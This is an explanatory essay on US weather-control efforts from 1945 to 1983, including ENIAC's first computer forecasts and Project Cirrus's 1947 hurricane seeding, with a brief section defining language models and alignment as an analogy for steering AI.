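# Mid-century weather control and what it teaches about steering advanced AI

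## What is the difference between predicting a system and controlling it?

Weather control is the attempt to change rain, storms or climate on purpose. Its most ambitious period in the United States ran from 1945 to 1983. Scientists and officials expected that once they could forecast weather by computer, or trigger it by seeding a cloud, they would soon be able to control it. Forecasting succeeded, but large-scale control did not. Nine US states were still seeding clouds on a smaller scale in 2024. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reviewed studies that estimated increases in rain or snow of 0 to 20 percent.

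Much of the hope for weather control rested on three programmes. The first was computer forecasting at Princeton. At the end of 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann called leading scientists to a meeting there, and they agreed that deliberate weather modification might be possible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*. The group he then assembled produced the first computer weather forecasts in 1950. In the second, Project Cirrus (1947–1952), General Electric's research laboratory and the US military dropped dry ice into clouds and, in October 1947, into a hurricane, according to *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment* by NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency. The third, Project Stormfury (1962–1983), seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to try to weaken them, but ended without showing that it could.

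### Prediction, simulation and control

Predicting a system means saying what it will do, either if left alone or after a specified intervention. One way to predict is simulation, which computes the system's behaviour step by step from a model of how it works. Numerical weather prediction does this by solving equations of atmospheric motion on a computer. Controlling a system means acting on it to reliably bring it to a chosen state. Someone who can change a system but can't reliably bring it to a chosen state influences it without controlling it.

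A barometer can help a sailor predict a storm, though not control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the barometer to explain the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the storm, but the reading does not affect the storm. A sailor who sees the needle fall does well to reef the sails, but pushing the needle back up would not stop the storm.

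This test works only if whoever moves the needle ignores the air pressure, perhaps by letting a randomising device pick the setting. An experimenter who checked the pressure first and set the needle to match would still see storms follow low readings, and might wrongly conclude that barometers cause storms.

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short guide to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, sets out his notation for this distinction. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that an observer *sees* x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that someone *makes* x happen. For the barometer, P(storm | low reading) is high, but P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm. We cannot in general work out the effect of making x happen from observation alone. For instance, a shop cannot predict from past sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its prices,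 because customers may then behave differently.

Unlike a barometer, a simulation can be used to answer a "do" question if it has the causes right, because its user can change a number in the model, run it again and compare the results. That made computers attractive to people who wanted to change the weather. According to the American Institute of Physics, the main difficulty was working out how the atmosphere would respond to a given intervention, and short of trying one, only a computer model offered any hope of an answer. But getting the causes right is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small-scale model can mimic a natural phenomenon and still leave out processes that become important at full size. Even a perfect simulation might show that none of the available interventions would work. The simulation-to-control gap is the distance between being able to simulate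 or forecast a system and being able to bring about a chosen outcome in it.

### What control needs besides a forecast

A system can also be controlled without being predicted. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C with no forecast of the weather outside. A sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the chosen value, and a furnace turns on or off to close the difference. When a cold front arrives, the room cools a little and the furnace runs for longer. *Control Systems*, from the engineering association IEEE, describes control systems in general as this same loop of sensing, computing and acting.

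This is feedback, which means measuring the result of an action and using the measurement to correct the next one. Feedback can handle things the designer did not know about, such as an open window. It can also go wrong. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies a standard control textbook, warns that badly designed feedback can make a system unstable and can feed a sensor's errors into the system's behaviour. The first problem occurs in an unfamiliar shower when the bather finds the water cold, turns the tap too far, and is scalded half a minute later. Course notes from the University of South Australia use the shower to argue that control requires a model as well as feedback, since the bather has to learn roughly what each tap does. Even the thermostat relies on a simple model, in which running the furnace warms the room.

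So some ability to predict is usually part of control, but only part. Control also needs:

- Knowledge of the present state. One thermometer will do for a room. An atmosphere is harder, because instruments sample it only here and there.
- A means of acting, applied to something that really is a cause. The barometer's needle fails on this count.
- Enough control authority, meaning how far the available means can move the system compared with the forces already acting on it. Suppose a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. A 4,000-watt heater can then hold it at most 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature. On a night of −10 °C the house will never get past 10 °C, however clever the thermostat and however accurate the forecast.
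- Feedback. This is difficult where natural variability is large, that is, where the system goes through big changes with no intervention at all, because the operator cannot easily tell which changes to take credit for.
- An agreed goal. A household can settle on 20 °C. Rain is more contentious: the American Institute of Physics records that when a community tried to bring rain on itself, people downwind would hire lawyers to argue that it had robbed them of theirs.

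### How seeding makes a cloud freeze

In the programmes relevant here, cloud seeding meant adding dry ice or silver iodide to a cloud to freeze its supercooled water, which is water that is still liquid below 0 °C. Supercooled water is common in clouds, where droplets can stay liquid for a long time and sometimes at several tens of degrees below freezing, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Supercooled water*.

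Droplets can do this because ice can't form until a few water molecules fall into the pattern of an ice crystal, in a patch big enough to grow rather than melt. In pure water this may not happen until about −38 °C, according to *Surface reconstructions govern ice nucleation on silver iodide* (Hütner, Conti and colleagues, 2025). A solid particle with a suitable surface gives the molecules something to line up on, so freezing begins at higher temperatures. Ordinary dust in cloud droplets typically triggers freezing between −6 and −10 °C (*Snow Crystals*, 2019).

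Dry ice, frozen carbon dioxide at about −78 °C, works by cold alone. Vincent Schaefer (1946), in *The Production of Ice Crystals in a Cloud of Supercooled Water Droplets*, reported from General Electric's laboratory that a rod cooled in liquid air had the same effect. A pellet falling through a cloud chills the air along its path below the critical temperature, about −39 °C according to Time's *Weather or Not*, and leaves a trail of minute ice crystals. Because the vapour pressure over supercooled water is higher than over ice, water evaporates from the droplets and settles on the crystals, which may become heavy enough to fall as snow or rain.

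Silver iodide works as a template for ice instead. Its atoms form a hexagonal lattice whose spacing is within 2 percent of that of ice, and it can start freezing at about −4 °C. *Surface Structure of Polar Silver Iodide (0001) in Various Liquids* recounts that Bernard Vonnegut, also at General Electric, picked it out in 1947 because of this match. The match is only part of the explanation. When Hütner and colleagues imaged the crystal atom by atom in a vacuum, they found that ice spread in a continuous layer over the face that ends in silver atoms but formed only isolated clumps on the face that ends in iodine. They traced the difference to the way each surface rearranges itself, but experiments with the silver-iodide surface in liquids found no sign of a rearrangement. People have seeded clouds with silver iodide for nearly eighty years while researchers are still investigating how it works,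 which shows that a trigger can be useful long before anyone has a full theory of it.

Freezing also gives off heat, known as latent heat: about 335,000 joules for each kilogram of water, from the figure in the Glossary of Meteorology's *Fusion*. That is 160 times what it takes to warm the same mass of ice by one degree, by the comparison in NSIDC's *latent heat of fusion*, a definition from the US snow and ice data centre. Spread through a cloud, however, it does not go very far. If each kilogram of air carries q kilograms of supercooled droplets, freezing all of them warms the air by roughly

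ΔT = L × q / c

where L is the latent heat and c, about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree, is the heat needed to warm air. One gram of droplets per kilogram of air gives a third of a degree. An early seeding patent, *Method of crystal formation and precipitation*, put the local warming at up to 0.8 °C.

Warming a cloud by a few tenths of a degree can still matter, because warmed air rises. "Dynamic seeding", which NOAA's *hurricane seeding diagram* explains, relied on this effect. The extra heat was supposed to strengthen the cloud's updraft, draw in more air from below and make the cloud grow rapidly upwards. Most of the energy comes from the cloud and its surroundings, and the aircraft only triggers the process, so the seeder has almost no control over a cloud with little supercooled water (a small q).

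### The parts of a hurricane

A hurricane gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into droplets. A typical hurricane is about 480 km across. The eye at its centre is usually 32 to 64 km wide, with sinking air, a mostly clear sky and winds that seldom exceed 24 km/h. The eyewall, a ring of tall thunderstorms around the eye, usually contains the strongest winds. Further out, curved bands of cloud and rain called rainbands spiral outward. These figures come from NOAA, which compares the storm's rotation to a figure skater who spins faster by pulling in the arms. Both are examples of the conservation of angular momentum. If we ignore friction and the Earth's rotation, an air parcel's speed around the centre multiplied by its distance from the centre stays constant, so air that moves in from 60 km to 30 km doubles its speed.

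Stormfury's designers wanted to use this relation in reverse. They reasoned that if seeding made the clouds just outside the eyewall grow, those clouds might replace it with a new eyewall farther from the centre, where the winds would be slower. A similar change sometimes happens naturally in intense hurricanes, when an outer ring of thunderstorms forms, moves slowly inward and deprives the old eyewall of moisture. The storm weakens during this process but can later return to its old strength or exceed it.

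### What it means to steer a language model

These AI systems are mostly built around language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it a piece at a time. The core of each model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. The network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large model has many billions of them. They stay the same between conversations unless someone trains the model further. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes while processing a text, and they change with every word.

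A computer sets the weights through training, starting from random values. It gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the network gave probability p to the piece that came next, the error is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. The computer then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network is very good at continuing text. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other programs give to its attempts, until it behaves like an assistant. So a language model begins as a predictor of text, but the separate question of whether people can predict the model is the one that matters for steering.

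Steering such a system means controlling it in the sense defined above, by acting on it to bring its behaviour reliably to a chosen state. We use "steering" to avoid confusion with "AI control", the name of a separate research programme. Developers can act on a model by training it further to change its weights, adding written instructions to its input, or altering its activations while it runs. The usual aim is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. That last condition is hard to meet because developers can only check the situations they think to test.

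The major writings on alignment do not appear to argue from von Neumann's forecasts, Cirrus or Stormfury, so the case for comparing weather control with AI has to rest on the historical record. It depends on whether progress in simulation really made weather control look near, why control failed when forecasting succeeded, and whether that history is a good model for claims about steering advanced AI.

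## What did the first computer forecasts achieve, and what control did their sponsors promise?

The promise of control came more than four years before the first computer forecast. In October 1945 Vladimir Zworykin, the inventor of a television camera and associate research director at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), wrote *Outline of Weather Proposal October 1945*. He thought that digital computers, which were just emerging, would soon solve the equations of atmospheric motion, or at least search old weather records quickly for situations like the present one. *Will Geoengineering Bring Security and Peace?*, by the historian James Fleming (2012), describes Zworykin's hope that a perfectly accurate machine would show exactly when and where a storm was about to develop, so that a rapid-response force could go there and act. The force might pour oil on the sea, put up barriers, or use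 giant flamethrowers or even atomic bombs to stop the storm from forming or deflect it from populated areas.

Zworykin thought that exact knowledge of the weather might allow control, provided someone could build the perfectly accurate machine. Von Neumann endorsed the proposal in a letter of 24 October 1945, also in fairly modest terms. He wrote that the computer would provide a basis for a scientific approach to "influencing the weather", a much weaker claim than controlling it.

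Officials heard the idea within three months, when Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the US Weather Bureau, gathered a dozen meteorologists, some of them military men, in Washington on 9 January 1946. Von Neumann and Zworykin came as guests to propose that von Neumann's planned computer might forecast the weather and ultimately control it, according to a history of Britain's Met Office quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *January 9, 1946* (2026). The meeting was meant to be secret, but the New York Times printed a detailed account two days later.

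Once the claim was public, people soon repeated it without its conditions. In October 1946 the New York Times reported that David Sarnoff, president of RCA, where Zworykin worked, had predicted that people would one day order rain or sunshine by pressing radio buttons. According to Fleming, Sarnoff wanted a World Weather Bureau to run global forecasting and weather control. A writer in the New Yorker asked who in such a bureau would decide whether a day would be sunny, and where exactly the bureau would send the storms it diverted.

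The Navy agreed to pay for something narrower. In May 1946 its Office of Research and Inventions accepted a proposal for a Meteorology Project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann worked. The project ran from 1948 to 1956, and its main goal was to investigate whether computers could predict the weather, according to *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch 2008). Its leader was Jule Charney, a meteorologist von Neumann had met at a conference in August 1946. Von Neumann also had a motive unrelated to control. He needed a hard scientific problem to show what his proposed computer could do, and he picked the weather from several candidates, as the historian Kristine Harper explains in *How did Scandinavian Visitors to the U.S. Contribute to NWP Development?* (2003). No computer had yet forecast the weather when the Navy agreed to fund this research, but the people behind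 it had already told officials that control might follow.

### Forecasting with one equation

Charney first had to decide which motions of the air to leave out. The full equations of motion cover nearly all of them, including gravity waves, which are fast ripples that matter little to tomorrow's weather but force a computer to take short time steps. If a wave can cross more than about one grid interval in a single step, errors grow until they swamp the forecast. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann (1950) put the speed of these waves at about 300 metres per second and estimated that steps would have to be 15 minutes or less. A one-day forecast would then need nearly a hundred steps, which was too many for the machine they had. Charney avoided this problem by deriving simpler equations in which gravity waves do not occur. The simplest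 version treats the atmosphere as a single sheet of air that obeys one rule.

The rule concerns vorticity, which measures how fast air spins about a vertical axis. Some of the spin belongs to the wind itself, as when air circles a low-pressure centre. This part is ζ. The rest comes from the turning of the Earth. Air at rest over the North Pole still goes round once a day with the ground beneath it, while air at rest over the equator does not spin about the vertical at all. This second part is f, and it equals 2Ω sin φ, where Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation and φ is the latitude. The team assumed that each parcel of air keeps the sum of the two wherever it goes:

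d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

If air with no spin of its own (ζ = 0) drifts north-east from latitude 45° to 55°, f rises from 1.03 to 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ per second. To keep the sum ζ + f constant, ζ has to fall to −0.16 × 10⁻⁴ per second, so the air starts to turn clockwise. This bends its path back towards the south, where f is smaller, and there it begins to turn the other way. These turns repeat over thousands of kilometres and form the long waves in the westerly winds that carry weather systems across the middle latitudes. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby had used the same equation to study these waves in 1939, but Lynch notes that his colleagues thought it much too idealised to yield an accurate forecast.

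The team did not have to measure spin directly. They worked from a map of the height, z, at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This surface lies roughly five and a half kilometres up. Away from the equator the wind there blows nearly along the map's contours, and faster where the contours crowd together, so the map supplies the wind. It supplies the spin as well, through

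ζ ≈ (g/f) ∇²z

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ∇²z measures how far the surface at one point dips below its surroundings. In the Northern Hemisphere a dip means that air is circling anticlockwise, and a hump means that it is circling clockwise. One map of heights was therefore all the data that a forecast needed.

The forecasters took those heights from the Weather Bureau's hand-drawn analyses, at 304 points on a grid of 19 by 16. Neighbouring points were 736 km apart at the North Pole and 494 km apart at latitude 20°. Charney and colleagues knew that such a grid could resolve only the largest weather systems, but the computer's memory limited the number of points, and a finer grid would have covered too small an area. From there the calculation went round in a loop:

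1. Work out the wind and the vorticity at each point from the differences in height between neighbouring points.
2. Work out how fast the wind is bringing in air with more or less total vorticity. Since the air keeps its total, this is the only way that the vorticity at a fixed point can change.
3. Convert that rate of change in vorticity into a rate of change in height, ∂z/∂t. This step has to deal with all the points together, because the dip at one point depends on the heights around it. Von Neumann devised a method for it that breaks the pattern into sine waves.
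4. Move the heights forward in time. The new height is the height one step *before* the present, plus twice the time step multiplied by the rate of change: z(t + Δt) = z(t − Δt) + 2Δt × ∂z/∂t. Programmers call this a leapfrog scheme.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new heights, and stop when the clock reaches 24 hours.

The team kept heights along the edge of the grid fixed throughout the forecast. Real heights there would have changed, but Charney had calculated that large-scale influences travel inwards at about the speed of the wind, so a modest margin around the forecast area would keep out most of the resulting error for a day. The team began with one-hour steps, or 24 rounds of the loop. They then tried steps of two and three hours and got practically the same forecasts.

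### A month with ENIAC

Von Neumann's own computer was not ready, so the team borrowed ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, from the US Army in Aberdeen, Maryland. It weighed 30 tons, contained 18,000 valves and usually broke down after a few hours. Five meteorologists arrived on 5 March 1950 and kept it running for 33 days and nights, with only short breaks.

Most of the time spent running the forecasts on ENIAC went on handling punch cards. ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so it punched each set of intermediate results onto cards, which people sorted and fed back in. According to Lynch, each time step required fourteen punch-card operations. Charney and colleagues counted about 100,000 cards and a million multiplications and divisions for the four forecasts, and as many again for the earlier trial runs.

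Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to make, so the team could "just" keep pace with the weather, as they put it. All four forecasts were for past weather. They started from maps of January and February 1949, and the outcome had been known for over a year. The lack of speed hardly worried Charney, who correctly regarded it as a purely technological problem. Two years later the institute's own computer repeated the work in five minutes, and when Lynch ran the main loop on a small laptop for his 2008 paper, it took about 30 milliseconds.

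### Were the forecasts any good?

In 1950 the team judged the results by eye. They called the forecast from 5 January 1949 "uniformly poor". It moved a deep low over the United States too slowly and gave it the wrong shape. Charney found the forecast from 31 January surprisingly good. The team blamed the errors partly on the coarse grid and partly on what their equation omitted, above all the way contrasts between warm and cold air feed energy into storms. Without that process, the equation could move a storm across the map but couldn't make a new one grow from those contrasts.

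Nobody scored the forecasts objectively until Lynch re-created them, using the original method and a modern reconstruction of the weather of 1949. He compared them with persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. Persistence takes no skill, so a good forecast should beat it, though that can be hard over a single day.

He used two main measures, and a lower score is better on both. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error in height across all points. The S1 score instead measures errors in the differences in height between neighbouring points, which determine the wind. It is calculated by adding up those errors, dividing by the sum of the differences (using the forecast or observed difference for each pair of points, whichever is larger) and multiplying by 100.

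| Case | Root-mean-square error, forecast (m) | Root-mean-square error, persistence (m) | S1, forecast | S1, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 2 | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 3 | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 4 | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Lynch describes the results on the first measure in two ways. In his opening summary, he says persistence beat the forecast in three of the four cases. Later in the paper, he says the forecast was worse in case 1, better in case 2 and about equal in the other two. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because persistence had the smaller error in cases 1, 3 and 4, but by only 4 metres in case 3 and 1 metre in case 4. On S1, the forecasts beat persistence in all four cases, barely in case 1 and clearly in the rest.

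The same forecasts look mediocre on root-mean-square error and good on S1 largely because of a uniform error. In case 1, for example, the forecast heights were off by an average of 56 metres in the same direction, while persistence was off by only 9. This raises or lowers the whole surface without changing its slopes, so it increases the root-mean-square error but doesn't affect S1. To remove the uniform error, we can subtract its square from the square of the total error and take the square root. On Lynch's figures, that leaves errors of 98 metres for the forecast against 95 for persistence in case 1, and 94 against 115, 86 against 87, and 72 against 81 in cases 2 to 4. The forecasts were reasonably good at predicting how the pattern would move, but poor at predicting the overall height of the surface.

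A small change to the mathematics would have reduced the errors. The team had dropped a term that depends on how f varies with latitude. When Lynch reran the forecasts without this omission, the root-mean-square errors fell to 107, 89, 88 and 72 metres, low enough to beat persistence in three of the four cases.

There were only four cases, and Lynch's starting maps differ somewhat from the originals, so the exact margins don't deserve much weight. But a much less formal test from the time supports the same conclusion. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist whose own attempt to calculate the weather by hand had failed badly, showed the published maps to his wife Dorothy and asked her whether the computer or persistence had come closer in each case. She thought the computer was slightly better on average. Richardson still told Charney that the results were an enormous scientific advance,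 which seems fair given the earlier state of the field.

Computer forecasts went into regular operation within about five years of this advance, and evidence quickly accumulated that even the single-sheet model could match traditional forecasts. More elaborate models at first did worse, so forecasters returned to the simple one, which continued to provide useful guidance for almost a decade.

However, the 1950 model was of almost no use as a guide to controlling the weather. In principle, it could have predicted the effects of one kind of intervention, a change to the heights on the starting map. It could not predict whether oil, smoke, dry ice or a bomb would cause such a change, because its equation contains no heat, moisture or clouds. It also could not represent hurricanes, since a typical one could fit between two neighbouring grid points even at latitude 20°.

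### What von Neumann promised in 1950 and 1955

None of this seems to have weakened von Neumann's confidence. The physicist Freeman Dyson, a colleague at the institute, heard him lecture on the aims of the computer project in about 1950 and recalled the lecture in *Birds and Frogs* (2009). As Dyson remembered it, von Neumann said the computer would divide the atmosphere at any moment into stable and unstable regions, and added, "Stable regions we can predict. Unstable regions we can control."

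The argument for control relied on instability. In a stable region of the atmosphere, small disturbances die away, and so do small errors in the observations, which is why forecasts there hold up. In an unstable region both grow, which makes forecasting harder but was supposed to make intervention easier. A small push could have a large effect, just as a light touch decides which way a pencil balanced on its tip will fall. No fleet of aircraft could match the energy of a hurricane, but if the aircraft arrived early enough and at the right spot, the atmosphere was supposed to supply the energy itself.

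Dyson also recalled that aircraft were to carry smoke generators. The smoke would absorb sunlight and so raise or lower the temperature wherever a change would have the most effect. To stop a hurricane, operators would find the unstable patch of air and cool it before it began to rise. Von Neumann expected computers to be powerful enough to map the unstable regions within ten years, with control following shortly after and becoming routine in the 1960s. Dyson remembered Charney as much more doubtful than von Neumann about what the computer could do. Dyson himself blamed the plan's failure on chaos.

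This account rests on Dyson's memory alone, almost sixty years later, and he wrote it down knowing how the story had ended. Retelling may have made the two sentences neater. The central idea is still credible, because Zworykin had proposed in 1945 to find places where storms were about to develop quickly and intervene there, and von Neumann had endorsed the proposal.

Von Neumann also wrote about climate control himself, in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay published by Fortune magazine in June 1955. Fortune's introduction told readers that his computer had produced new meteorological understanding that "may aid climate control". Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* reprints the passage on climate with a blogger's comments. Von Neumann began with rainmaking, which he thought the evidence suggested was attainable. He then turned to a much more powerful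 means of control, changing the share of the sun's energy that the Earth absorbs instead of reflecting. Thin layers of coloured matter, spread over ice or in the air above it, could melt the ice and change the local climate, at an estimated cost similar to that of building the railways. He wrote that polar cold spells and hurricanes "might be corrected or at least depressed".

Von Neumann used the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa to show how delicate the climate's balance was. Its dust stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. He estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees, and the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. This is a good argument that people could influence the climate with modest means. It is a much weaker argument that they could control it, because a veil of dust cools the Earth without letting anyone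 decide which regions get rain or where the next hurricane goes. Von Neumann recognized this difference but regarded it as a forecasting problem, and he wrote that knowledge of the atmosphere was "rapidly approaching" the level needed to predict an intervention's effects in detail.

The 1955 essay supports some of Dyson's account. Von Neumann expected people to tame hurricanes, wanted to do it by changing how much sunlight is absorbed, and thought better prediction was what they still lacked. But the essay mentions neither a division into stable and unstable regions nor aircraft with smoke generators. It also expects intervention later, probably "in a few decades", which suggests the 1970s or 1980s rather than the 1960s. Dyson may have remembered the schedule as shorter than it was. Just as plausibly, von Neumann may have grown more cautious in five years, or spoken more boldly in a lecture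 than he was willing to write.

In the essay, von Neumann was plainly afraid of climate control. He expected it to entangle every nation's affairs more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had, and to make possible kinds of warfare that nobody had yet imagined. His warning has force only because he believed that control was coming. He had "little doubt" that people could carry out the necessary analyses and intervene on any scale they liked, and he argued that trying to ban dangerous technologies would not work. Fleming reads the essay as a change of mind, in which von Neumann turned from endorsing climate control to warning against it. That reading is half right, because von Neumann still thought climate control was possible.

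In the early 1950s, a good forecast 36 hours ahead was still difficult, and most meteorologists considered control of the weather over whole mountain ranges, let alone continents, out of the question (Harper, 2017, *Make It Rain*). Von Neumann and Zworykin were convinced that it was a matter of laboratory time and money. Their prestige made federal leaders listen, and those leaders tended to dismiss the meteorologists' objections. Harper also lists Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric, among the eminent outsiders. Langmuir did not need a computer to make his case because he had already seen clouds turn to snow.

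## How did Project Cirrus get from a laboratory freezer to claims about steering storms?

Langmuir and Schaefer came to study clouds through their work on aircraft. For more than four years before Project Cirrus, members of their group at General Electric had worked on artificial fog, the static that rain and snow cause in aircraft radios, and wing icing, according to Langmuir, Maynard and colleagues (1948) in *Final Report Project Cirrus*. Wings ice up because supercooled droplets freeze as soon as they hit the metal. Schaefer was looking for a way to freeze the droplets in the air so that they would bounce off, as Marquardt explains in *Benchmarks* (2016).

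Within two years of his first success, Langmuir was publicly predicting the end of most hurricane damage. He reached this prediction through a series of inferences, and the early ones were much stronger than the later ones.

### From the freezer to a real cloud

In 1946 the two men used a $240 home freezer to imitate the sky on a small scale. They lined it with black velvet to make ice crystals visible, and Schaefer breathed into it to supply moisture, as Smithsonian magazine's *Climate Control* describes. At first they struggled to make anything like snow. Then, on a hot July day when the freezer could not get cold enough, Schaefer added a block of dry ice. His next breath immediately turned into thousands of tiny crystals.

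Anything cold enough could fill a supercooled cloud with ice. Vonnegut found that suddenly expanding gas also worked, because gas cools as it expands, but that a loud explosion by itself had no effect. Each cubic centimetre of expanded air yielded about 16 billion crystals.

Schaefer tried dry ice outdoors on 13 November 1946. He went up in a rented light aircraft, chose a four-mile-long cloud at 14,000 feet, and fed three pounds of crushed dry ice into it through a funnel. Within minutes the cloud turned to snow, which fell about 2,000 feet and evaporated. Langmuir, watching from the ground, shouted, "This is history!"

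Later flights dealt with the objection that a single cloud might have been about to snow anyway. Military crews flew over wide sheets of supercooled cloud and used dry ice to cut shapes in them, including the letter L, the Greek letter gamma and racetracks 20 miles across. Clouds often break up by themselves, but not into shapes like these. On every flight, the untouched cloud on either side of the line also showed what the seeded part would have done without dry ice.

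Langmuir's larger claims lacked this kind of evidence, which became a problem within weeks. In December 1946 Schaefer dropped a bigger load near the laboratory in Schenectady, New York. The clouds drifted on, apparently unchanged. A day later the biggest snowstorm of the season hit upper New York and Vermont, closing businesses for a week. General Electric's lawyers saw a huge potential liability and insisted on bringing in the armed forces, which had legal protection that the company lacked.

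Reichelderfer, the head of the Weather Bureau, thought that much of the rain and snow credited to Langmuir had natural causes. He also pointed out that the seeders chose "ripe" clouds rather than random ones. If, say, six in ten of the clouds a pilot considers ripe would produce rain without seeding, a treatment that does nothing will seem to work six times out of ten.

Under a military contract that began on 28 February 1947, the armed services came to run the flights while General Electric analysed the results. Langmuir and colleagues wrote that the project would pile up data of little value unless each flight was analysed carefully before its mistakes could be repeated. They wanted a full set of records within a week of every flight, but the project never met that target before the contract formally ended.

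### How could a few pounds of material matter?

For seeding to change a storm and not just open a hole in a cloud, its small initial effect had to grow. Langmuir had two reasons to think it could.

Langmuir developed a theory of rain in clouds warmer than freezing from equations he had first worked out in 1942 for a smoke generator. A large drop in a cumulus cloud collects smaller ones until it grows too big and breaks up. If the updraft is strong enough to carry the fragments back up, they can grow and break in turn. Langmuir called this a chain reaction. If each drop leaves two surviving fragments, twenty rounds turn one drop into more than a million. He published thirteen tables of the conditions a cloud must meet before the process can start. Under his theory, a drop of water could start the reaction only in a cloud that already had the updraft and the water to sustain it.

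The other reason was the number of particles in silver iodide smoke. Vonnegut measured up to 10¹⁶ active particles per gram at −20 °C. A cubic mile contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ cubic inches, so one gram could supply a particle to every cubic inch in roughly 39 cubic miles of air. These numbers made it easy to imagine treating a whole region's weather for very little money.

At −10 °C, however, a gram gave only about 10¹³ particles, enough for one twenty-fifth of a cubic mile. The smoke also acted slowly, with ice crystals still forming in the cold chamber 50 minutes after Vonnegut put a sample in. They formed 30 to 40 times faster at −13 °C than at −10 °C. The effect of a release therefore depended heavily on where the wind took it and how cold the air was when it got there. This made it reasonable to look for effects far downwind, but very hard to predict where they would appear.

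The group also had a rough check on the idea that more particles mean more rain. Vonnegut and Raymond Falconer estimated that American smelters were losing about a pound of silver to the air every hour. If the silver combined efficiently with iodine in the air, it could seed 10,000 to 100,000 cubic miles an hour. They looked at climate records from Utah and the rest of the western United States and found no significant trend in rain or snow that matched the output of silver. Perhaps little of the silver became silver iodide, in which case the records can't be used to judge seeding. Still, the result gave no support for inferring rainfall from a count of particles.

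### The hurricane of October 1947

The project tried seeding a hurricane in its first year. Hugh Willoughby, an atmospheric scientist who later worked on Stormfury, told Marquardt that nobody had thought through what the seeding would do or yet knew how a hurricane's clouds were arranged.

The storm they chose, which the Air Force called King, crossed Florida on 12 October and headed north-east over the Atlantic. It seemed ideal because it was moving away from land. The next day three aircraft caught up with it, 350 to 415 miles east of Jacksonville depending on the account. According to NOAA, a B-17 bomber seeded the storm at the level of the cloud tops. A second B-17 followed half a mile behind and 3,000 feet higher to photograph the results, and Schaefer directed both from a third aircraft. The crews lacked the equipment to navigate safely through the middle of the storm, so they stayed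 out of the eye and the heavy rainbands and seeded the outer clouds.

Published figures for the amount of dry ice run from 80 to 200 pounds. According to NOAA's account, which cites the project's own 1952 history by Barrington Havens, the crew scattered 80 pounds along a track of more than 100 miles, then dropped two lots of 50 pounds each into the top of one large cumulus cloud. The total was 180 pounds, or 82 kilograms. The 80 pounds given in Guinness World Records' *First cloud seeding experiment on a tropical cyclone* counts only what was scattered along the track, while Marquardt's 80 kilograms rounds the full amount. Weather Modification History, an online timeline, gives 200 pounds without a breakdown.

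The crews doubled back and saw that the deck of cloud had begun to break up along the track. This fits the earlier experiments on sheets of cloud, and the dry ice may well have been responsible. The big cumulus kept growing after the two drops, but this is much weaker evidence because that kind of cloud grows anyway. Reade points out in *The Unrealized History of the Military's Utilization of Weather as a Weapon* (2015) that the aircraft carried no suitable weather instruments to record changes in the clouds before, during and after seeding. The evidence consisted of photographs and what people could see from the windows.

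When the scientists went back the following day, they had trouble finding the hurricane. It was nearly 100 miles west of where they expected it, moving due west and getting stronger. On 15 October it came ashore just south of Savannah, Georgia, with winds of about 165 km/h, killing one person and causing $2 million in damage in Georgia and South Carolina.

### Did the seeding turn the storm?

Langmuir announced that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the hurricane's course. People in Savannah were furious, and some threatened to sue. The Air Force denied that its aircraft had taken part and quietly admitted it only in 1953. Commanders also refused to release flight details and data, so outsiders could not check Langmuir's claim.

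Langmuir's case rested on timing. The storm was moving away from land, aircraft seeded it, and it then turned round. The rarer such turns are without seeding, the stronger this evidence is. Suppose that a hurricane in King's position would turn this way by itself one time in fifty, and that seeding, if it works, always causes the turn. Seeing the turn then multiplies the odds that seeding works by fifty. To end up 99 percent sure, at odds of about 100 to 1, Langmuir would have had to start with odds of 2 to 1 that dry ice in a hurricane's outer clouds would turn it. If natural turns were more common, he would have needed even more confidence at the start.

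Turns seem to have been fairly common that season, judging by the storm paths traced in the Air Weather Service's *Report on the Off-Season Operations of the Air Force Hurricane Office 1947-1948* (1948). Before anyone seeded it, King appeared to swing abruptly left after crossing Cuba and abruptly right at the Dry Tortugas, west of Key West. A week earlier, an unseeded storm had travelled north off the Florida coast, curved west and gone inland near Brunswick, Georgia. That storm was not fully tropical, so the comparison is imperfect.

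At the Weather Bureau, Reichelderfer assigned three of his staff to find an unseeded hurricane with a more closely matching track. They found one from 1906 that, according to Smithsonian magazine, had made the same turn in mid-ocean and done just as much damage on shore. The threats of lawsuits faded after they published the case. The precedent proves that a hurricane can take this path without seeding, but it doesn't rule out that seeding changed this one's course.

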